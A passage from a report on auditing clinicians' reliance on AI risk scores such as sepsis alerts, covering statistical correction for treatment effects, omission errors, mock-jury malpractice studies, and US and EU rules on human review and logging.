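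A multilevel model pulls each clinic's rate towards the average, more strongly for clinics with fewer alerts. Suppose true rates vary between clinics with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 50%. A clinic that acted on 80% of 100 alerts would get an estimate of about 74%, while one that acted on 80% of 10 alerts would get about 59%. This prevents many false accusations, but it can also hide a real difference at a small clinic.

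To compare reliance and not just treatment rates, the model needs a separate term for the alert in each clinic:

log-odds of treatment = patient characteristics + effect of the score + *u* + (*b* + *v*) × alert

*Alert* is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. *u* is the clinic's general readiness to treat, *b* is the average effect of an alert, and *v* is how much the effect at that clinic differs from *b*. Clinic A would have a high *u* and a low *v*, and Clinic B would have a low *u* and a high *v*. Ranking clinics by treatment rate would mix *u* and *v*.

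Estimating *v* takes a lot of data. With 100 patients on each side of the threshold and treatment rates near 50%, a simple estimate of one clinic's jump has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the difference between two such clinics has a margin of about 20. Estimates can also become outdated as staff change. A teaching hospital described by CAP Today tracks sepsis alerts by location, and staff respond to about 50% to 60% of them within 30 minutes. New staff keep arriving and moving around the hospital, so last year's rate for a department may reflect people who have left.

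Clinicians at a clinic with a low *v* may be using information that the score lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) tests for this in emergency patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which estimates whether someone with bleeding in the gut will need hospital treatment. Among patients with the same score, it examines whether those whom doctors admitted had more adverse outcomes than those sent home. If so, the doctors knew something that the score did not capture. The test works less well when admission itself prevents the outcome.

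### When treatment changes the outcome

Hospitals can also misjudge whether clinicians were right to act if they rely on outcomes. Suppose 30 of the 100 flagged patients at each clinic would have the event without treatment, treatment prevents half of these events, and staff cannot tell in advance who the 30 are.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who would have the event untreated | 30 | 30 |
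| Number of those 30 treated | 27 | 6 |
| Events prevented | 13.5 | 3 |
| Events observed | 16.5 | 27 |
| Apparent PPV | 16.5% | 27% |

The model has the same true PPV of 30% at both clinics, but it looks much worse at the one that treats more of its flagged patients. A manager at Clinic A might respond by telling staff to be more sceptical of the model, and more patients would then have the event. An audit would make a similar mistake if it counted every treated patient who had no event as a case of over-reliance. On average, 76.5 of A's 90 treated patients had no event, but 13.5 of those 76.5 stayed well because of the treatment.

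The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to give less care. If they withhold treatment from patients predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows when this happens and notes that a model may rank patients less accurately after deployment because using the model helps patients.

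Hiding the alerts for a random group of patients avoids most of the problem. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) recommends using the control group of a randomised trial in this way, and gives a method for reweighting the treated group so that its data can be used too. A hospital can also run the software before launch without showing clinicians the alerts. Once every clinician sees the alerts, either approach requires the hospital to hide some of them again.

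Without such a group, the simplest correction is to exclude the treated patients. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) found in simulations that this works only when treatment is unrelated to risk. Excluding treated patients would also leave only ten patients at Clinic A.

Weighting can help when doctors treat sicker patients more often. Suppose 50 of 100 flagged patients are severely ill and have a 50% risk of the event, while the other 50 have a 10% risk, which again makes 30 events without treatment. Doctors treat 90% of the severely ill and half of the others, leaving 5 severely ill patients and 25 others untreated. Each untreated group has 2.5 events on average, so the apparent PPV among the untreated is 5 out of 30, or 17%. To correct for this, each untreated severely ill patient is counted as ten patients and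 each of the other untreated patients as two. This gives 25 + 5 = 30 events per 100 patients, the same as without treatment.

This fails if doctors treat every severely ill patient, because the records then contain no untreated patients who were as ill. It also fails if doctors choose whom to treat using something missing from the record, such as how the patient looked. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used simulations to show that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. Over-reliance may therefore be hardest to audit in the clinics that most need an audit.

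A hospital that knows how well the treatment works can calculate backwards. At Clinic A, 16.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) gives 30. The answer depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If the hospital assumed that treatment prevented a third of events instead of half, it would get about 24. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which tests a model against estimates of how long patients would have gone without the event if untreated.

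Another option is to predict untreated outcomes with a model built on patients from before the treatment was introduced. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) explains when comparing these predictions with observed outcomes gives a valid estimate of the treatment's effect. The comparison cannot show whether the risk score is accurate if the same score supplies the predictions.

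Retraining the score on the new outcomes can make matters worse, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains. A model retrained at Clinic A would predict a risk of 16.5% for patients like these. Fewer of them would then trigger an alert, so fewer would get treatment and their risk would rise back towards 30%.

The take-up effect avoids this problem because it counts treatments rather than events. It can measure how much the alert changed decisions even where nobody can tell how many of them were right.

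### Errors when no alert came

Omission errors are harder to find than mistaken responses to alerts. A log records how clinicians respond to alerts, but a patient who stays below the threshold usually triggers none. If a doctor feels reassured by the lack of an alert and orders no tests, the record looks the same as if the doctor had examined the patient and found nothing wrong.

The threshold method alone does not solve this. Suppose that before launch, clinicians ordered blood cultures for 45% of patients both just above and just below the threshold. After launch, they order them for 60% of patients just above it and 35% of those just below. The jump is 25 points, but alerts prompted only 15 points of extra testing. The other 10 points come from clinicians ordering fewer tests when no alert appeared. A hospital can separate these two effects only if it has scores from a silent period and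 nothing else changed testing in the meantime.

A similar comparison can detect over-reliance on false alerts. *Effect of a Sepsis Screening Algorithm on Care of Children* (2021) compared how often children with false sepsis alerts received intravenous antibiotics during five months when the alerts were hidden and during a later five months when clinicians could see them. The same design could test whether patients with sepsis who never triggered an alert were treated more slowly after launch.

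Chart review can help show whether clinicians missed something they could have seen. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving reviewers only the information available at the time, and hiding the model's output and what later happened to the patient. In its example, reviewers judge whether a patient is recovering normally three days after pancreatic surgery, using only results that had arrived by 6 a.m. The hospital then looks for the first sign the clinicians suspected a problem, such as a note, an unplanned test or a treatment. If reviewers could recognise the problem at 6 a.m. and the first such sign came at noon, the delay was six hours.

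These signs are imperfect because some tests are routine and doctors often write notes late. To show that a missing alert caused a delay, the hospital would also need to compare delays with those of similar patients treated before the software's launch or on wards without it.

In the example at the start of this report, 20 of the 875 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a random sample of 100 of their charts would contain about two cases. Finding 50 cases would take nearly 2,200 charts. It is more efficient to review every patient with recorded sepsis and no alert, mixed with patients who did not have sepsis so that reviewers cannot guess who had it. A small random sample is still useful for finding patients whose sepsis nobody recorded.

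Planted test cases avoid the need to search routine records. A hospital could put old cases with known answers into its training system, including some where the score had wrongly stayed below the threshold. Half of the clinicians would work with the software running and half without it. If 70% of those without the software recognised sepsis, but only 55% of those with it did when it gave no alert, the lack of an alert had misled some of them. The hospital should not run this test by putting false low scores in real patients' charts.

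Clinicians who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, and they have no patient to examine when they work from a training record. But every clinic can receive the same cases, so differences between the clinics' patients cannot explain differences in the results.

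## Mock-jury trials and the liability of the clinician

A log of overrides can help a hospital study reliance, but it could also become evidence in a lawsuit. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused an injury. Courts have set few precedents on how AI changes this, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court.

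Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have therefore used mock jurors, members of the public who read about an invented lawsuit over a radiologist's reading of a scan and decide whether the radiologist was at fault. Neither these experiments nor the others below tested a risk score, so their results apply to tools such as sepsis alerts only by analogy.

### The missed brain bleed and the missed lung cancer

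The first experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Its 1,334 participants were all US adults whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died after delayed treatment. Participants answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

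The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the facts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
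| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with no AI, a correct flag raised the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed by about 17 percentage points, while an AI that also missed the bleed lowered it by only about 6. Jurors have some reason to give a flag weight, since it warned the radiologist and suggests that the bleed was visible. But they read about only one flag, which turned out to be right, and a radiologist may have correctly dismissed many false ones before it.

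Information about errors can supply some of that context. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they had data on the AI's errors. The 33% figure comes from jurors who were given the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, and that once they know it makes mistakes, they sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it. This does not explain the drop from 50% to 33%, because the radiologist and the AI agreed in that version. Participants may instead have thought it reasonable to rely on a negative result that is usually right.

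For a sepsis alert, the equivalent information would be the PPV. A doctor at Michigan who dismissed a true alert from version 2 of Epic's score could tell a jury that about 87 in 100 such alerts were false. No one has tested whether that would persuade jurors.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team reused the brain-bleed case in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. This time the AI flagged the bleed in both versions, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous during a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then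 again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient.

A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points for that 22-point difference. Penn State says participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the relative increase is 41%. The 53% who sided with the patient after two readings is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so a second reading may remove most of the added liability risk from disagreeing with a correct flag.

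The experiment does not separate the effect of looking twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A radiologist who read the scan twice after the flag might get less credit from jurors. The result concerns the doctor's legal risk, not the patient's safety, since the radiologist missed the bleed on both readings. Forming an opinion first did not make physicians more accurate in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Radiology practices would also have to accept longer reading times in exchange for the legal protection, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026).

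### Why a doctor might follow a flag they doubt

If a radiologist disagrees with 1,000 flags and ten of them are right, ordering another test for every patient would find the ten, but the other 990 tests would find nothing. Overriding every flag would avoid those tests, but each of the ten missed patients could sue, and most mock jurors would side with the patient. The radiologist bears the legal risk of missing the ten, while patients and insurers bear most of the cost of the 990 tests.

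Bernstein worries that AI will encourage defensive medicine, which means ordering tests mainly to reduce legal risk. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients suffer anxiety, discomfort and higher healthcare costs as a result. The mock-jury experiments measured only what jurors think, so they don't test these claims about doctors' behavior. The 73% and 75% figures describe cases in which the doctor was wrong, the patient was badly harmed and a lawsuit followed, so the chance that any one override leads to a lost lawsuit is far smaller.

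In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) describe a small pilot that tested whether radiologists act differently when they expect the AI's results to be kept on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI the first time. In the other three sessions, they saw results from a sham AI that was wrong about 12 of the X-rays. The researchers told them in one of these sessions that the AI's results would be deleted, and in the other two that the results would be kept.

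| Errors on X-rays where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded follow-up after a false flag | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer after a false all-clear | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The difference between "deleted" and "kept" was statistically significant only for false flags. Five radiologists each read eight false flags, or 40 readings per session, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. Most of the increase in unneeded follow-up, 29 of the 35 points, occurred even when the radiologists expected the results to be deleted. If these figures are typical, fear of a record explains only a small part of over-reliance. However, nobody in this experiment could be sued, and real lawsuits might frighten doctors more.

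Radiologists who work with AI do not necessarily trust it over their own judgment. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a June 2026 survey, asked 65 radiologists about a tool for detecting brain bleeds. Half trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who thinks the tool is wrong can still order another scan to be safe, however, and a survey about trust would not detect that.

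### An override record as protection or evidence

The record of an override could help either side in court, depending on what the doctor wrote. If the doctor examined the patient, wrote down why the alert seemed wrong and planned another check, the record would show that the doctor took the warning seriously. If the record contains only a click on "dismiss", the patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor ignored the warning. This is a reasonable inference from the double-reading result, but the jury experiments did not vary what the doctor had written.

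Mock jurors seem to give doctors credit for forming a judgement before seeing the AI's result. But a record of that judgement could hurt a doctor who suspected sepsis, then saw a low score and sent the patient home. The jury would learn that the doctor had been right and then changed course, in a case that might otherwise have looked like an ordinary mistake.

Some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout* (2026). Deleting the findings might slightly reduce the pressure to follow false flags, but it would remove the evidence that auditors need.

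Hospital rules can add to the pressure. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* (2026) describes a policy at a traditional Chinese medicine hospital in Shenzhen that makes clinicians liable for any harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation. If both the clinician and the AI were wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case and divide the liability. A clinician who is unsure therefore has a personal reason to agree with the AI. The policy partly offsets this by making clinicians liable if they skip the required verification.

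### Blame for following bad advice

Clinicians who follow an AI's mistake can still be blamed for it. In a mock-jury study, half of the jurors found a radiologist at fault for missing a brain bleed that the AI had also missed. That share was no higher than for a radiologist who worked without AI, so relying on the AI's wrong result did not seem to count against the doctor.

Experiments on treatment advice have produced similar results. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would face more liability, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United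 States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of lay juries.

Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean less blame.

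| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows describe the same treatment and the same harm, as do the last two. Americans rated each treatment 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation, so ratings varied much more from person to person than with the AI's advice. Among German physicians, the AI's support made a significant difference only for the unusual dose, where it raised ratings by 0.76 points.

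When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants in all three groups judged doctors about equally whether they followed the advice or rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The results also support Baird's concern, because every group gave its lowest average rating to rejecting standard advice from an AI. However, all the ratings come from one invented cancer case, and the German physicians, who worked at academic hospitals, may not judge as court experts would.

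Overriding AI could become even riskier legally for clinicians if its use becomes routine. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) relays the argument that courts may one day treat ignoring an accurate tool as negligence. No court decisions yet support this prediction.

### Blame for hospitals and developers

Surveys suggest that people blame the clinician first. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (2026), a Romanian survey that allowed multiple answers, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found in 2025 that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that responsibility shifts unfairly to doctors because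 doctors seem to control the technology.

The jurors in Bernstein's study could not find a hospital liable instead, because the patient had sued only the radiologist. A hospital's decisions may matter more with risk scores than with scans, because the hospital sets the alert threshold, decides who receives the alerts, and may leave staff with more alerts than they can check.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one of the few court cases, a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

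### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a framework for clinical AI liability on October 29, 2026. It gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when others control much of how the tools are built and used. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit.

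In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular AI product to be responsible for harmful errors the product causes.

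The AMA's best argument concerns errors that a physician cannot check, such as a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. BEACON's misleadingly low scores after old lactate tests are a similar problem, because a doctor who saw only the score could not have detected the error.

The proposed protection's effect on reliance is less clear. "Used as intended" could cover a doctor who follows a false alert but not one who overrides a true alert, which would give doctors another reason to follow alerts they doubt. A law that also protected well-documented overrides would avoid this. Patients could also lose out if the law protected the doctor and a licence like Alabama's protected the developer. The AMA's proposals on insurance and vendor responsibility seem intended to prevent this, but they would have to pass together with the protection for doctors.

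There is little evidence on whether moving liability away from physicians would make them less careful. In an experiment by Liu and Wu, telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not make them more accurate, but a message in an online exercise is weak evidence of how they would respond to a change in the law.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally agree developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, because hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in an opaque system. Device makers are more wary of new duties, and their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed's objection concerns regulation rather than liability for patient injuries. Martin Hilbert,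 who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, says courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, and that responsibility cannot rest with the end user alone.

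## Rules on human review and documentation

Malpractice courts examine a risk score only after a patient is harmed. Regulators try to act earlier by deciding what developers must disclose about a score and who must check it. The main rules are three American ones and the European Union's AI Act, and all four have changed since October 2025.

| Rule | Who has to act | Position on December 5, 2026 | Record it produces |
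|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration guidance | Developers | Final, revised in January 2026, not binding | Description of the software and how developers tested it |
| Federal certification of health record software | Developers of certified software | Duty to describe predictive models ends on December 28 | 31 facts about each model |
| Section 1557 anti-discrimination rule | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funding | In force | None prescribed |
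| EU AI Act | Developers and hospitals | Law since 2024, but its duties for medical devices start on August 2, 2028 | Automatic logs |

None of these rules requires anyone to record what a clinician thought before seeing the score. The American records describe the software, so they can help a hospital decide how much its clinicians should rely on a score, but they don't show how much clinicians actually rely on it.

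### Which risk scores the FDA treats as devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information such as diagnoses and test results. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

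FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, links the last criterion to automation bias. The FDA uses the same two categories as the cockpit research, errors of commission and errors of omission, and says automation bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. The agency therefore does not accept that clinicians can independently review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions, so such software remains a device.

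The guidance contains dozens of examples, several of which closely resemble the scores that hospitals use.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alert for sepsis or stroke, from patient records | Device |
| Alert for deterioration, from hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, with no such deadline | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
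| Risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |

Epic's sepsis alert resembles the first example, and its Deterioration Index resembles the second. Mayo Clinic's ECG software is a device for a different reason, because it analyses a signal. The Berlin kidney score, which looks 360 days ahead, would probably belong with the lung transplant example if an American hospital used it. Vanderbilt's 30-day suicide score doesn't closely match any of the examples.

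Software can count as a device even if the FDA has not reviewed it. In 2022, MedTech Dive reported that Epic's sepsis tool was in use without FDA clearance.

The 2026 revision mainly relaxed the rules for long-range scores. According to the National Law Review, under the 2022 version the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, which made the software a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples of this policy include the two long-range scores in the table.

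The FDA moved its objection to software for time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach is the same. The FDA still has not defined "time-critical". It also issued the revised guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

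It makes sense to worry more about urgent decisions, but having time does not guarantee a proper check. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

The FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption list the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and tell the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Telling the clinician about data problems could help with errors like BEACON's falsely low scores after an old lactate test. A description of the test population could also show a hospital that the developer never tested the score on patients like its own.

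But the fourth criterion concerns what the software allows a clinician to do, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians review anything. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing. A test that included some wrong scores would measure over-reliance directly, but the FDA does not ask for one in its guidance.

Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. These reports could expose a serious case of over-reliance if someone connects the injury with the score. Staff are less likely to make that connection when the software gave no alert.

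### The federal label for predictive models

Hospitals in Medicare's data-sharing programmes use federally certified health record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the requirements that a 2023 rule, HTI-1, added for certified software that offers predictive tools. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including who paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also have to carry out risk management.

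Both duties end on December 28, 2026. The federal health IT office (ONC) removed them in a rule called HTI-5, which it finalised in October. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back much of its December 2025 proposal but kept the removal of the AI labels.

In the proposal, which Healthcare Dive quotes, ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the labels had improved patient care, for example by leading hospitals to remove deficient algorithms. That is true, but the requirement was less than a year old at the time. ONC's other reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance was expensive, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule.

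Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the labels were meant for the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, not for doctors treating patients. This is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians, because a label that nobody opens at the bedside could still help a committee choose an alert threshold or decide not to buy a score.

Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because the agency does not intend to enforce device rules for some long-range risk scores. After December 28, a hospital could install one that no federal agency has reviewed and that has no federally required label. The FDA's fourth criterion still gives developers a reason to publish some of the same information, but the agency only recommends doing so.

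Even a complete label could not have revealed over-reliance or under-reliance, because it contains nothing about what clinicians did. It could still show that a score deserved less reliance than it was getting. For example, Epic's first sepsis score ranked patients much less accurately at the University of Michigan than in Epic's own tests, and a hospital needs the developer's figure in writing to notice such a difference.

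The 2023 rule also called for something closer to an audit of reliance, which was feedback records that a hospital could export. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), these records list the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The requirement applied to evidence-based interventions, such as a reminder drawn from a clinical guideline, but not to predictive models. Such a record would show who followed or dismissed an alert, but an auditor would still need to know whether the alert was right and what the clinician had planned to do before it appeared.

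Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and keep their own records of overrides. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small hospital that buys whatever its health record supplier offers has much less bargaining power.

### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The term covers risk scores and, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, tools without software, such as a paper flowchart for triage.

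The rule requires hospitals and other providers to make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic. They must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The deadline for compliance was May 1, 2025.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down other parts of the rule, on gender identity, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remains in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted before the deadline that HHS had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down several of its online compliance guides.

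The duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, which are a poor guide to which tools have problems. BEACON predicted circulatory failure less accurately in women than in men, and a similar gap can appear in a model that never uses the patient's sex. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a model, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the gap.

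The rule does not require any specific record. A hospital might keep only a list of its tools and some accuracy test results, which would not show how much clinicians rely on the tools. But the ban covers how providers use a tool, so a thorough hospital would also compare how clinicians respond to it for different groups of patients. Suppose a sepsis score is equally accurate for men and women, but doctors act on 60% of true alerts for men and 40% for women. Testing the model alone would find no bias, even though more women would go without timely treatment. Breaking down the override records by sex would show the difference and could point to under-reliance on alerts for women.

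### Oversight and logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias".

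Article 26 also requires hospitals that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals must monitor the system and inform the developer if it may be putting patients at risk. These duties go further than a warning about automation bias. A warning alone would probably achieve little, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directions.

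Article 12 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with this year's amendments marked.

These logs could be more useful for studying reliance than anything the American rules require, depending on what developers choose to record. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, whose logs must include who checked the result. The developer of a medical system might therefore log every score and alert without recording who saw them or what they did next. An auditor could use such a log to find the patients whom a sepsis score had missed, but not to tell whether the low scores had reassured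 clinicians.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs for some scores. A hospital that deleted the Berlin kidney score's logs at that point would lose the early predictions before it knew whether they were right.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties, which gives hospitals time to prepare. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the high-risk duties now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems, they start on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament. These systems include software that prioritizes ambulances or triages emergency patients, so a dispatch tool like the Swedish one may have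 to comply earlier than a sepsis alert on a ward.

The details may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the European Commission has proposed making medical device law the main framework for these products. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the July amendments also let the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. A European hospital that wants logs of clinicians' reliance on AI risk scores in 2026 has to ask its supplier for them.

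### What hospitals check for themselves

Hospitals' own tests matter more now that the American label is about to disappear. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from their health record supplier. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias.

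Hospitals were more likely to report local tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems, or developed their own models. The hospitals that depend most on a supplier's figures may therefore be the least likely to check them. The positive predictive value of Epic's updated sepsis score was twice as high in Oregon as at Michigan. Without a local test, clinicians cannot tell which of the two their hospital resembles, and so how much to rely on the score.

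Newer figures are more encouraging. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a September 2025 brief, ONC reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated it after installation. Some of the increase in evaluation since 2023 may come from differences in which answers the two analyses counted. The gap in use was still wide, at 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% of independent hospitals.

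Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "evaluated" could mean a full study or a quick look at the supplier's dashboard. The figures also concern the models, so a hospital could truthfully report testing for accuracy and bias without having looked at how clinicians responded.

A small hospital may have too few patients to test a sepsis score reliably, even if it can afford the test. If it admits 2,000 patients a year and 2% have sepsis, it has 40 cases to test the score on. An estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If half of those 40 patients were women, the margin for women alone would be about 21 points, so the hospital could detect only a very large bias. Small hospitals would get better estimates by pooling their records or using results from a larger hospital with similar patients.

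### Whether human review protects patients

The FDA's exemption and Article 14 both give an important role to a person who can question the software. Supporters of human review can cite cases where it changed many decisions. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians did not confirm sepsis alerts for about 15,400 patients without sepsis, but they also did not confirm alerts for about 2,200 patients who had it.

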